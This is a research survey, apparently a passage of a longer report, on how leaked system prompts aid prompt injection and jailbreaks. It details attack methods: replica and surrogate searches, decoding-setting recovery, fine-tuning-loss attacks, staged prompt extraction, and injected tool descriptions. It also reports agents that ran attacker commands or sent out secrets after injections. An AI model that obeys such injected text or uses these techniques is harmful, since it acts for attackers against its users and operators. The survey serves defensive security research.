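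Even this much knowledge doesn't guarantee success. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested such searches on simulated agents for office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email. Each gradient-based search ran for 800 rounds of 256 candidates and took about an hour and a half. When the attacker knew the task and all the surrounding text, the attacks succeeded 23.0% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

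A method that needs only the target's replies did better, at 44.6%. It has one AI model write an injection, another score the agent's response, and the first revise the injection. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradients in the first method with random token suggestions, it worked about as well as before. The main benefit of a replica may therefore be free, unobserved trials rather than gradients.

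The leaked prompt also reveals the ordering tool's name and that orders above $5,000 need approval. Knowing the approval limit helps the supplier choose a realistic target. The tool's name may matter less, because the model already has the prompt in its context and can fill in such details itself. Hofer and colleagues found that aiming for a plain sentence agreeing to the action worked better than aiming for the exact tool request, which is long and easy to get slightly wrong.

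### Where the replica can differ from the service

The replica reproduces M(p, x), but the real service also applies the post-processing f. For example, a filter might block an order that the replica would place, and a leaked prompt seldom describes the filter.

The input x can differ too. The supplier doesn't know how the employee will phrase the question, or which other documents the assistant will have read by then. An attack that works when the note is the only document may fail when the note is the fifth of six.

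An attacker who downloads the public model also can't assume that the service runs it unchanged. *Snare* (2026) tested adversarial suffixes (optimised text that an attacker adds to the end of a request) on models before and after LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Suffixes made for one version almost never worked on the other. This LoRA training was designed to disrupt such attacks, so ordinary fine-tuning might disrupt them much less.

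Mistakes in the extracted prompt also cause differences, though a wrong reorder threshold would probably matter less to the supplier than a wrong approval limit.

### Recovering the decoding settings

The replica also needs the service's decoding settings, which determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The best-known setting is the temperature τ, which makes probable tokens more probable when it is below 1 and narrows the differences between token probabilities when it is above 1.

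Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, showed how to recover such settings from outside. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities that the model itself gives to two possible next tokens, and b₁ and b₂ the frequencies with which those tokens appear in the service's replies. Then

τ = ln(a₁/a₂) / ln(b₁/b₂)

For example, suppose the model gives "boxes" a probability of 60% (a₁) and "packs" 20% (a₂), a ratio of 3. If the service writes "boxes" nine times as often as "packs" (b₁/b₂ = 9), the temperature is τ = ln 3 / ln 9 = 0.5. The attacker estimates b₁ and b₂ by sending the same text about 10,000 times, and can get a₁ and a₂ by running the base model on that text as a reference.

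The reference model's input should ideally include the service's hidden prompt, but Naseh and colleagues found a way to do without it. They simulated services that put a one-sentence prompt before a story several hundred words long, and gave the reference model only the story. The longer the story, the less the hidden sentence affected the next token. For GPT-2 with true temperatures of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.9, they estimated temperatures of 0.640, 0.793 and 0.892.

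This attack doesn't always need a leak. The stock assistant would be harder to attack without one, because its prompt is a page long and concerns a narrow job. With the leaked prompt, the attacker could give the reference model exactly the same input as the service.

Working out even the most complicated combination of settings took only about 400,000 very short queries, which would have cost between $0.80 and $40 across the four sizes of GPT-3. Naseh and colleagues tested only services they had set up themselves, on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo. If a company has fine-tuned its model, the public version is no longer a good reference, though some settings can be worked out without one. Randomly replacing about a tenth of the service's tokens made the temperature estimates wrong by around 0.1 to 0.2.

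An attacker may not need great precision. If δ makes the target far more probable than any other reply, the assistant will usually write it at any ordinary temperature. Temperature matters more when an attack barely works.

### Averaging over guessed prompts

If the company names its model but its prompt doesn't leak, the supplier can write k guesses, p₁ to pₖ, and look for

δ* = argmax_δ (1/k) Σⱼ log P(t | pⱼ, x, δ)

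The added text now has to work reasonably well with every guess, so the search can't rely on a quirk of one wording. This usually makes the search harder, but the text it produces is more likely to work with a prompt the supplier has never seen. Even an attacker with the exact prompt may need to average over x, since they don't know what the employee will ask.

Hofer and colleagues tested this second kind of averaging by optimising each injection over 18 combinations of user task and attack, then trying it on 80. On Qwen3-4B, the gradient-based attack succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 23.0% when they optimised for each task separately. The method that used only replies succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 44.6%. Not knowing the task apparently didn't reduce the attacker's success rate, but it increased computing time for the gradient-based attack from 1.5 to about 22 hours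 per search.

That doesn't show that hidden prompts are equally unimportant. The attacker knew the prompt templates and tool definitions in both cases, and the 80 test combinations included tasks used in the optimisation. The travel agent is a better test because Hofer and colleagues left its tasks out of the optimisation. The reply-based attack worked nearly as well there on Qwen3-4B but never worked on GPT-5. The gradient-based attack lost more of its success on Qwen3-4B.

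Partial knowledge of a prompt may be enough. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that plants a malicious record in an AI agent's long-term memory. The attacker first recovers the layout of the agent's prompt, such as where it puts memories and facts about the user, then fills that layout with invented content to make 13 stand-in prompts, from 372 to 1,958 words long. Optimising over 5 to 10 of the 13 worked about as well. In this attack, at least, the exact wording mattered less than the layout.

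A bad guess at the hidden prompt can mislead the search for an attack. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) studies image models whose hidden prompt is an example picture with its correct result. An attack optimised with an arbitrary example can become tied to that example's colours or layout. The attacker therefore pairs the picture they want to attack with the service's own answer to it, and uses that pair in place of the hidden example. An attacker targeting a text service could similarly use a prompt reconstructed from its replies.

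Optimising an attack for too long can also tie it to one text. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that poorly optimised suffixes made for one harmful request worked on different requests 71.3% of the time, more often than suffixes with lower losses. Its proposed explanation is that heavily optimised suffixes fit the exact tokens of the original request. These experiments changed the user's request, not the system prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about leaks.

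### How much does the exact prompt matter?

*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) reports results for 300 jailbreaks that software had found by attacking Llama-2-7B-chat without a system message. On that same model, they succeeded 100% of the time without a system message, which was guaranteed by how they were selected, and 7% of the time with a long one.

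The researchers used a program that rewrites known jailbreaks until they work. For each model, they made a separate set of 300 jailbreaks under each of three conditions: a short message, a long message and no message. They then tried each set under the other two conditions. The results for two of these sets on three models were as follows.

| Model | Message used to make the jailbreaks | Success with short message | Success with long message | Success with no message |
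|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | None | 31.0% | 7.0% | Used to make them |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Long | 34.3% | Used to make them | 36.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 16.7% | 13.6% | Used to make them |
| GPT-3.5 | Long | 83.6% | Used to make them | 91.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | None | 95.0% | 93.7% | Used to make them |
| Vicuna-13B | Long | 97.7% | Used to make them | 95.7% |

The fairest comparison in the first row is between 31.0% and 7.0%, because the jailbreaks were developed without either message. The difference is still large, but it doesn't show that the attacker needed to know the long message. That message may protect the model better even against an attacker who has read it.

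The GPT-3.5 results suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the real prompt might be able to develop jailbreaks against a strict one instead. Jailbreaks made against the long system message usually worked in the other two settings, while those made without a system message rarely worked when there was one. Using the long message helped much less on Llama-2-7B-chat, and on Vicuna-13B nearly every jailbreak worked regardless of the message.

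Replacing the messages with synonymous sentences of almost the same length also changed the success rates considerably on every model except the two Vicuna ones. An attacker with only an approximate copy of a prompt may therefore misjudge how well a particular jailbreak will work.

Newer tests confirm that the system prompt affects whether jailbreaks succeed. In *RAID* (2025), every jailbreak method did worse when the models had their default system prompts. One method, COLD-Attack, succeeded 50% of the time on Llama-2-7B with a basic prompt and 20% with a complex one. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested one attack on two Llama-2 models with 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, and found preliminary evidence that such prompts change how easily a model can be jailbroken. Neither paper compares an attacker who knows the prompt with one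 who doesn't.

Some attacks carry over to unseen prompts. PLEAK's queries and the strings that Geiping and colleagues optimised both extracted system prompts that were not used in the optimisation. Extraction transfers more easily than some other goals, however, because "copy the text above" means the same thing whatever the prompt contains. An attack that tries to place an unauthorised order depends on the particular tools and rules in the prompt.

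In a direct test, researchers would optimise δ for one model and one target with the exact prompt, with a paraphrase, and with an average of guesses, then try all three results on the real service. None of these experiments does that, so it remains uncertain how much the exact wording helps a white-box attacker.

### Surrogates for closed models

If the model is closed, a leak reveals the prompt p but not the weights, so the attacker can't calculate gradients or, usually, log P(t | p, x, δ). They can instead optimise δ on an open-weight surrogate with the leaked prompt prepended and hope it also works on the closed model.

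Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models without further optimisation. On larger Qwen models, between 22% and 36% of attempts succeeded. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fewer than 2% succeeded. The rate was higher on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7% for injections optimised over many tasks.

Other attacks seem to transfer more easily. *Exploring PLeak*, from the security company Trend Micro, advises using a surrogate from the target's own model family, but its queries for leaking prompts, optimised on Llama models, worked even better on Mistral's models. Trend Micro tested the queries on only five prompts, all of which it wrote itself.

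In Hofer and colleagues' tests, attacking the real model through its replies worked somewhat better than using a surrogate, but it still succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts on GPT-5. Over four searches, the version of the attack optimised for many tasks succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations. The 5% figure therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. With the leaked prompt, such an attacker could practise on a rented copy of the model instead of on the service itself.

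These results will also go out of date as companies replace their models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. An attacker who has tuned an injection to one version may have to start again on the next.

### Loss values from a fine-tuning service

For a time, attackers could use the training loss from Google's Gemini fine-tuning service as a substitute for log P, as Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) did in *Fun-tuning*. Customers uploaded inputs with the outputs they wanted, and the service reported the loss so that they could follow the model's progress.

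The attacker sets the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, so low that the model stays practically the same. The reported loss then indicates how improbable the wanted output is under the model. If the input is the leaked prompt, the user's question and a candidate δ, and the output is the target t, a lower loss means a more promising δ.

The search compares about 1,000 candidates at a time, keeps the best and makes further small changes to it. It needs no gradients, so this is a grey-box attack. The reported loss included an unknown amount that depended on the input, so the candidate ranked first by this loss wasn't always the best, but it was usually among the better ones.

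Labunets and colleagues tested the method on 40 prompt injections from PurpleLlama, a public collection of security tests. They required the model to follow the injected instruction without mentioning it to the user. For comparison, they ran the search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Model | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
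| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The losses therefore account for about 21 percentage points on each model. The random search also beat the original injections, probably because the researchers kept the best result from 45 rounds for each example. An attacker can do the same, but choosing the best of many noisy scores makes the success rates somewhat higher than they would be on a fresh test.

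Each attack took 90 fine-tuning jobs, which ran for roughly 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The whole experiment cost less than $10 because fine-tuning was free at the time.

All these results assume that the attacker knows the system prompt and the user's question, because both were part of every input to the search. If a service hides its prompt, the attacker would first need a leak or would have to average over guesses at the prompt. Labunets and colleagues didn't test guessing, so their work shows what an attacker can do after a leak but not how much the leak helps.

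The attacks also worked on other Gemini models. Those made on 1.5 Flash succeeded 60.5% of the time on 1.5 Pro and 89.0% on 2.0 Flash. But the random search succeeded 85.5% of the time on 2.0 Flash, so using the losses added little there.

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate and required at least four examples per batch, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. The following month, it retired the last model that customers could fine-tune through the Gemini API, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. As of November 2025, Google still offered fine-tuning through Vertex AI, its platform for businesses. Labunets and colleagues couldn't recheck the limits there in April 2025, so it is unclear whether Google tightened them too.

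OpenAI has also restricted fine-tuning. It raised the minimum learning rate around January 2025, while Labunets and colleagues were trying their method on GPT-4 models. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used self-service fine-tuning can't start, and OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027.

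## How much does a leaked prompt help prompt injection and jailbreaks?

A leaked prompt can make prompt injection much more effective, but how much it helps depends heavily on the attack and the target. In the fairest comparison so far, on simulated coding agents, an automated attack succeeded 20% of the time without the agent's prompt and 70% with it. A newer experiment on a chatbot found an even larger rise, but the researchers also changed the attack's wording when they added the leaked prompt.

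### What the attacker gains from reading the prompt

To get an unnecessary order from the stock assistant, the supplier has to write an instruction in a delivery note that the model will follow. Without seeing the assistant's prompt, they can write only something generic, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions and order more gloves. Delivery notes don't normally contain such demands, and AI companies train their models not to follow them.

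The supplier can use the prompt to tailor the attack. Because the assistant reorders when fewer than 40 units remain, a note that falsely reports 35 boxes left may be enough to trigger an order, unless the assistant checks the shelf count first. The supplier can keep the order below $5,000 so that no manager sees it. They can also copy the layout and phrasing of the developer's rules, and the model may treat a good imitation as part of the prompt.

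Leaked refusal rules show an attacker which requests to avoid, and leaked tool names help the attacker choose a goal. For example, a malicious supplier who doesn't know that the assistant can place orders might never try to trigger an order.

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, used leaked prompts this way against six real coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on a developer's computer. They first connected their own tool, whose required fields asked for the agent's instructions. Models that would refuse this request in chat often filled in the fields, as they would fill in a city name for a weather tool. This extracted more of the prompt than earlier methods on 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model.

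The researchers then used each recovered prompt to tailor an injection. The tool's description led the agent to call the tool, and the tool's reply contained an instruction to run a command. They got the agent to run commands on every combination they tested. But because they built the attacks on recovered prompts, these results don't show how well the attacks would have worked without those prompts.

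### Extracting a prompt in stages

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tried to measure what the leak contributes. They also introduced an extraction method, ExtraHerO, for long prompts and for services that show users only a processed final output. It works in stages:

1. The attacker starts from a general template with spaces for the service's role, task, input format, workflow, output format, tools and restrictions.
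2. One language model writes a question for the service. Another compares the reply with the template and notes what is still missing, and the next question asks about that gap.
3. Once there is a rough version of the whole prompt, the software splits it into parts and repeats step 2 for each. It builds on the parts it has already recovered, so each question looks like a continuation of the conversation.
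4. The software stops working on a part when the replies add few new words and the notes on missing material stay the same. If the notes stay the same but new words keep appearing, the model is probably inventing text, and the software tries a different line of questions.
5. A final pass joins the parts into one prompt.

Li and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, using 150 system prompts that ranged from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. GPT-4o wrote most of the shorter prompts, and the longest came from commercial services.

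One of the 150 is for a warehouse bot much like the stock assistant. The bot has three tools and considers a new order when fewer than 10 units remain. ExtraHerO recovered all three tools and the threshold, but also added duties not in the original, such as regulatory compliance.

To judge whether extraction helps a later attack, the researchers defined adversarial utility as

U(p′) = ASR(p′) − ASR(none)

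where ASR(p′) is the attack success rate with the extracted prompt p′, and ASR(none) is the rate without one. The attack was a prompt injection that tried to make the chatbot print a fixed, harmless sentence. They ran it with prompts from ExtraHerO and five older methods, including output2prompt and PRSA. The others were plain requests, RememberTheStart, which asks the model to continue from the prompt's likely opening words, and T-GPS, which repeatedly revises a draft of the prompt.

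The table also gives the share of structural keywords that each method recovered. These are terms such as tool names, roles and restrictions.

| Source of the extracted prompt | Structural keywords recovered | Injection success | Adversarial utility, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% | 27.3 |
| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% | 39.3 |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% | 57.3 |
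| Plain requests | 16.53% | 54.00% | 40.7 |
| RememberTheStart | 19.96% | 66.67% | 53.3 |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% | 63.3 |

The gain from the worst method is only 6.67% according to the paper's text, but 27.3 percentage points according to its results. The 6.0% improvement in the abstract is ExtraHerO's improvement over T-GPS, not over an attack without the prompt.

### Does the leaked text explain the rise?

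The two conditions differed in more than the leaked text. Without an extracted prompt, the injection told the model to ignore its instructions and print the sentence. With an extracted prompt, the injection asked the model to say the sentence to confirm that it had received the text that followed, which was the extracted prompt. The second version drops the demand to ignore instructions, the best-known sign of an injection, and makes the sentence look like an ordinary acknowledgement.

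Let A(w, t) be the success rate with wording w and attached text t. The measured rise then splits into two parts:

A(new, extracted) − A(old, none) = [A(new, unrelated) − A(old, none)] + [A(new, extracted) − A(new, unrelated)]

An "unrelated" prompt is one of similar length and format taken from another service. The first bracket measures the effect of changing the wording and attaching a block of text that looks like a prompt, and only the second measures the value of the leak.

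Li and colleagues didn't measure A(new, unrelated), so their results can't separate the two brackets. The missing control would test the new wording, with an unrelated prompt attached, on the same 150 chatbots. Testing the old wording with the extracted prompt would also help.

The output2prompt result gives a rough idea of what the control might show. The texts output2prompt produced contained almost none of the structural keywords, yet injection succeeded three times as often with them as with no text. In the warehouse example, the plain request recovered no prompt, only an offer to help if the user supplied a product number. An attacker learns nothing secret from that reply, but injections built on the results of plain requests still succeeded 54.00% of the time.

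Some of the rise probably comes from the extracted text. All six methods used the same new wording, but their success rates differed by up to 36 points. Methods that recovered more keywords generally did better, although T-GPS beat RememberTheStart with about half as many. The extracted texts also differed in length and style, so the 36-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the leaked content.

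Li and colleagues suggest that an injection needs only the most important restrictions and can tolerate errors in the rest. That might explain why T-GPS did well, but not output2prompt's result, since output2prompt recovered hardly any of the restrictions.

Other experiments confirm that wording alone can matter a lot. *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks for testing agents, compares four ways of phrasing the same injection on GPT-4o. A message that presented the attacker's task as important and urgent worked clearly better than the others, including one that told the model to ignore previous instructions.

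*Decision Hijacking* (2026) reports a stricter test on a system that assigns probabilities to possible decisions. The researchers changed only the attacker's wording. Adding a demand to ignore all previous instructions lowered the average probability of the decision the attacker wanted. The probability changed little in most cases but fell considerably in a minority. Li and colleagues' experiment used this older wording, so its attack without the leaked prompt may have been unusually weak.

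Their chatbot attack was also a poor test of how much a leaked prompt helps an attacker. It tried to make the chatbot print a harmless sentence, which requires no tool and no knowledge of an approval limit or a refusal rule.

### Agents that operate a screen

The same paper's tests on six agents are closer to realistic misuse. The agents read the screen and then tap, click or type for the user. MobileAgent and AppAgent operate phones, Browser Use and SeeAct operate websites, and Agent-S and UFO operate desktop computers.

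The attacker controls a web page that the agent visits. The page displays questions meant to extract the prompt, and the agent types its answers into a box. ExtraHerO recovered 76.92% of the structural keywords from MobileAgent but only 4.00% from SeeAct, whose tool descriptions are very wordy. The older methods recovered no keywords in most cases.

For the injection, the attacker played a website owner who wants to stop agents from completing their users' tasks. The text on the attacker's page always began with the same demand that the agent ignore its instructions. Without an extracted prompt, the attacker then told the agent to finish immediately. With one, the attacker first used a language model to search the prompt for the action that ends a task, then told the agent to use only that action. This comparison is fairer than the chatbot one because the leak supplies a specific fact and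 the rest of the wording changes little.

Li and colleagues report that ExtraHerO improved adversarial utility on agents by an average of 30.5% over existing methods. That figure measures only the gain from better extraction, so it doesn't capture the whole benefit of having a prompt. The attack did worse on Browser Use, so the researchers used another action from the leaked prompt to open a new tab and send the agent to a dead-end page. A generic injection couldn't have named that action, but an attacker could also have learned it from Browser Use's public GitHub project.

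Li and colleagues also tested a simple defence on the chatbots by adding an instruction not to disclose the prompt. ExtraHerO's keyword recovery fell from 49.90% to 14.60%, about the same as RememberTheStart's 14.81%. (The 49.90% is higher than the 30.89% in the main test, presumably because the researchers used a different selection of prompts.) Similarity in meaning fell much less, from 81.41 to 72.64 out of 100.

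PRSA and output2prompt, which use harmless-looking questions, recovered slightly more keywords with the defence than without it, though both stayed below 8%. None of the attacks was designed to get around such an instruction, so an attacker who tried to might recover more.

The researchers didn't repeat the injection test with this defence. Injections had worked fairly often even with texts that contained almost no keywords, so the defence might reduce the leak much more than it reduces injection.

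### Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QueryIPI*, come closest to isolating how much a leaked prompt helps an attacker. They kept the attack method the same and varied how much of the target's prompt it received. They tested it on five simulated coding agents built from the leaked prompts of real products and run on Claude Sonnet 4.

The attacker adds a tool to the agent, which reads the tool's description alongside those of its own tools. The description has to make the agent run a harmful command regardless of what the user asks. In each of up to 20 rounds, a language model writes two new versions of the description, and another model scores the agent's responses from 0 to 100. The best version goes into the next round.

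The leaked prompt helps at two stages. The first draft of the malicious description imitates the style of the agent's real tool descriptions. Later, if the agent refuses the command, the language model searches the leaked prompt for the rule that caused the refusal and rewrites the description to avoid it.

| Simulated agent | Success with no prompt | Success with a related public prompt | Success with the exact prompt |
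|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

The related prompts came from a public GitHub collection and represented the outdated copies an attacker might find online. On average, they worked as well as the exact prompts. Changing a few lines after a leak may therefore give a developer little protection from this kind of attack.

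The benefit also varied widely between agents. The exact prompt added 72 percentage points to the attack's success rate on Trae but only 10 on Cline, where the attack already succeeded 61% of the time without the prompt.

Each percentage comes from 100 tests, which paired only 10 harmful commands with 10 user questions each. Differences such as 80% versus 93% could be due to chance, but a difference as large as 1% versus 73% almost certainly isn't.

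A bigger reservation is that the method was designed to use the target's prompt, which is the main source for both its first draft and its revisions. A real attacker without the prompt might choose a different approach. Handwritten descriptions adapted from the earlier attacks on coding agents succeeded 50% of the time on the same five targets. Those earlier attacks drew on leaked prompts, so the 50% doesn't cleanly measure what an uninformed attacker can do either, but it suggests that 20% may underestimate what an attacker can achieve without the target's prompt.

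The attacks also succeeded less often on real products and on other models. With more training questions and the exact prompts, success averaged 87% on the simulated agents but 50.4% on the real products. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in the simulated agents with GPT-5, Grok-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, success averaged 26%. They didn't try the no-prompt version on the real products, so the 50-point benefit was measured only in the simulation.

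Knowing smaller details seems to help less. *AgentDojo* tested an injection that addressed the model and the user by name. The attack succeeded 45.8% of the time with neither name and 47.7% with both correct, a negligible gain. But a wrong user name cut success to 23.2%, and a wrong model name to 23.7%. This result suggests that an attacker without a leak does better by leaving such details out than by guessing them.

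*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated this test and only partly reproduced the results. The success rate was 12.69% with neither name, 16.79% with both correct and 11.1% with either one wrong. Knowing the names helped slightly more than in the earlier test, and a wrong guess lowered the success rate far less. Both experiments concern names, which an attacker can often find elsewhere, and neither gave the attacker any information about the prompt's rules.

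An attacker may also gain little from knowing what the user will ask. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) describes attacks on AI code editors through files of coding rules. For each way the developer phrased the request, 17 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded. Success did depend on how convincingly the attacker framed the harmful instruction, and a leaked prompt could help with that framing.

Newer models are harder to attack, and the attacker's skill now matters a lot. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 100 simulated tasks. In one task, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the model log blood pressure readings. Sixteen AI agents worked together on each attack, sharing notes and learning from the target's responses.

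These researchers varied whether attackers could see the target model's reasoning, which is different information from its prompt. The attackers ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash and had up to 150 attempts per task. Seeing the reasoning raised their success rate from 27% to 39% of tasks when the target was also Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 0% to 8% when it was Gemini 4 Argon.

Using Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, with the reasoning hidden, raised the rates to 66% and 13%. In this experiment, making the attacker more capable therefore helped more than giving it more information. With all 320 attempts, this attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon on 34% of tasks.

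The attackers were trying to trigger a specific tool call with specific values, so they already had the kind of detail a leaked prompt provides. The weaker attackers still almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's external defences for these tests, so attacks on the complete product would probably succeed less often.

### Turning a stolen prompt into a jailbreak

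In the best-known experiment on jailbreaks, *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (October 2023), Wu, Li and colleagues stole the system prompt of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images. They gave the model a random picture and an unfinished conversation in which a user had asked for the prompt, then asked it to complete the text. This worked 72% of the time.

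They then gave the stolen prompt to GPT-4 and asked it to find weaknesses and write a jailbreak that would make GPT-4V name the people in 100 photographs of celebrities, which GPT-4V's safety training and instructions forbade. If the jailbreak failed, GPT-4 received the refusal and tried again.

| Request | Any real name given, English | Correct name given, English | Any real name given, Chinese | Any real name given, Thai |
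|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard jailbreak | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak made from the stolen prompt | 59% | 52% | 5% | 0% |
| The same with manual changes | 99% | 95% | 82% | 54% |

The researchers counted any real person's name as a success, even the wrong one. The difference is small in English, but in Thai the final version gave the correct name for only 31% of the photographs.

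The 99% figure is poor evidence of how much the leak helped, because people had improved the jailbreaks by hand with several known tricks. These included invented scenarios that made the request seem innocent, which the standard jailbreak in the comparison didn't use. The paper's example of an improved jailbreak is a story about an animation competition. It has no obvious connection to a system prompt, so a person might have written something similar without the leak.

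Wu, Li and colleagues ran one test in which only the attacker's knowledge changed. With the stolen prompt, GPT-4 produced a working jailbreak within two rounds in 27% of attempts (elsewhere, the paper gives about 39%). Without it, GPT-4 produced none. They don't say how many attempts they made without the prompt, so the zero is hard to interpret. If the true success rate were 27%, five attempts would all fail about 20% of the time, while 20 attempts would all fail only about 0.2% of the time.

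They also found that a paraphrase of the stolen prompt could be enough to get past the model's restrictions. This agrees with the later result on coding agents, where a related prompt worked as well as the exact one. Both results suggest that an attacker benefits from knowing the rules, even without the exact wording.

Some refusals depend on those rules more than on training. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model that reads images, the researchers added a detailed policy against identifying people. The share of pictures for which the model gave a name fell from 44.7% to 4.1% in one version of the larger model, but only from 76.5% to 63.5% in one version of the smaller model. When a refusal depends mostly on a written policy, an attacker who has read the policy knows exactly which conditions to avoid. The prompt reveals less about how to get around a refusal that comes from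 training.

### Two real cases

Yang and colleagues cite two published vulnerabilities as evidence that leaked prompts lead to serious further attacks. The original disclosures only partly support this for one vulnerability and hardly support it for the other.

The first concerns Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In *Hijacking Windsurf*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, the researcher began by reading the agent's system prompt, which was available online. The researcher noticed a tool called `read_url_content`, which let the agent open a web address without the user's approval.

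A tool for reading web pages can also send information out, because the address it requests can contain data. In the demonstration, the researcher hid instructions in a source code file. When a developer asked the agent to analyse that file, the agent read another file containing passwords and keys and sent its contents to the researcher's server in a web request.

The leaked prompt helped the researcher find this flaw, a missing approval step, but the flaw would have been just as dangerous without the leak. A user of the editor could probably have discovered the tool by asking the agent to open a web page and noticing that no approval request appeared.

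The same blog post describes a second way to steal the data, in which the editor loads an image from the attacker's server. As described, this attack does not depend on Windsurf's prompt. The researcher had found a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot the year before.

Other researchers reported flaws in Windsurf that exposed data. The security company Tenable contacted Windsurf about `read_url_content` in July 2025 and later suggested requiring the user's approval for it. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes an attack through a project's README file. The agent found a secret in the project and sent it out, even with automatic execution switched off.

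Embrace The Red reported its findings to Windsurf on 30 May and published them about three months later, after Windsurf stopped answering questions about a fix. In September, Windsurf told Tenable that it was still considering a solution and thought some protections were already in place.

The second case, CVE-2024-5184, concerns EmailGPT, a browser extension that helped people write emails in Gmail. Black Duck (2024), the security company that found the flaw, reports that anyone with access to the service could submit instructions that took over its logic and made it reveal its system prompts, carry out unwanted requests, or both.

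Here the leak was one possible result of a successful prompt injection, and the attacker didn't need the prompt to start the attack. NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* gives the same order of events. Yang and colleagues say that the attack also bypassed execution controls, but neither the advisory nor the NVD entry mentions such controls.

The practical damage could also occur without a leak. Black Duck warns that an attacker could run up the operator's bill by sending repeated requests, because the operator pays OpenAI for each one. The company rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10 and advised people to remove the program after its developers did not respond for 90 days. EmailGPT's code was on GitHub, and the advisory describes the prompts as hard-coded, so an attacker could probably have read them there without prompt injection.

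## Should a prompt be secret, and what protects a service when it leaks?

Developers should write system prompts assuming that users will eventually read them. Defences can make extraction much harder, but no tested defence rules it out, and some of the strongest make the service perform worse. Passwords, spending limits and permissions are safer in ordinary software than in a prompt.

### The dispute over secrecy

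The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The advice appears in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, one of ten entries in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications. If a database password leaks with the prompt, the mistake was storing it there. If the prompt is all that keeps ordinary users away from an administrator's functions, the mistake was letting the model decide who may use them. OWASP adds that users will almost certainly work out many of a service's rules, even if they never see the wording. Serpa and colleagues still relied on the 2025 list in November 2026, which suggests that it remained the current edition.

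*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) summarises early extraction experiments by researchers who warned against regarding prompts as "secret sauce" because models expose them so readily. The ease of extraction is a good reason to expect leaks, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

Researchers who build defences reply that a leak harms the owner even if the prompt contains no password. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) compares prompts to the code of a software product. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) points out that a prompt can be a bigger competitive advantage than the model behind it, since rivals can often use the same model. The experiments on simulated coding agents suggest that a leak may also save attackers work.

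One of OWASP's examples helps reconcile the two views. A bank chatbot's prompt includes a daily transaction limit of $5,000, and OWASP warns that attackers who learn the limit could get around it. They could do so only if the bank relies on the model to enforce it. If the payment software checks every transaction, a customer who knows the limit still can't exceed it.

Cipher designers follow a similar rule that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This works because a key is short and easy to replace. A company whose whole product is a prompt has no equivalent of a key, so following OWASP's advice protects its accounts and customers but not its product.

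Companies differ on whether to keep prompts secret, depending partly on whose prompt it is. Anthropic publishes its prompts for Claude.ai, though not for Claude Code. OpenAI has posted the one for Codex, and xAI began publishing Grok's in 2025. A rival who reads these prompts still doesn't have the model. Alibaba and Baidu host other people's applications, and when Yang and colleagues reported prompt leaks, both companies classed the leaks as vulnerabilities.

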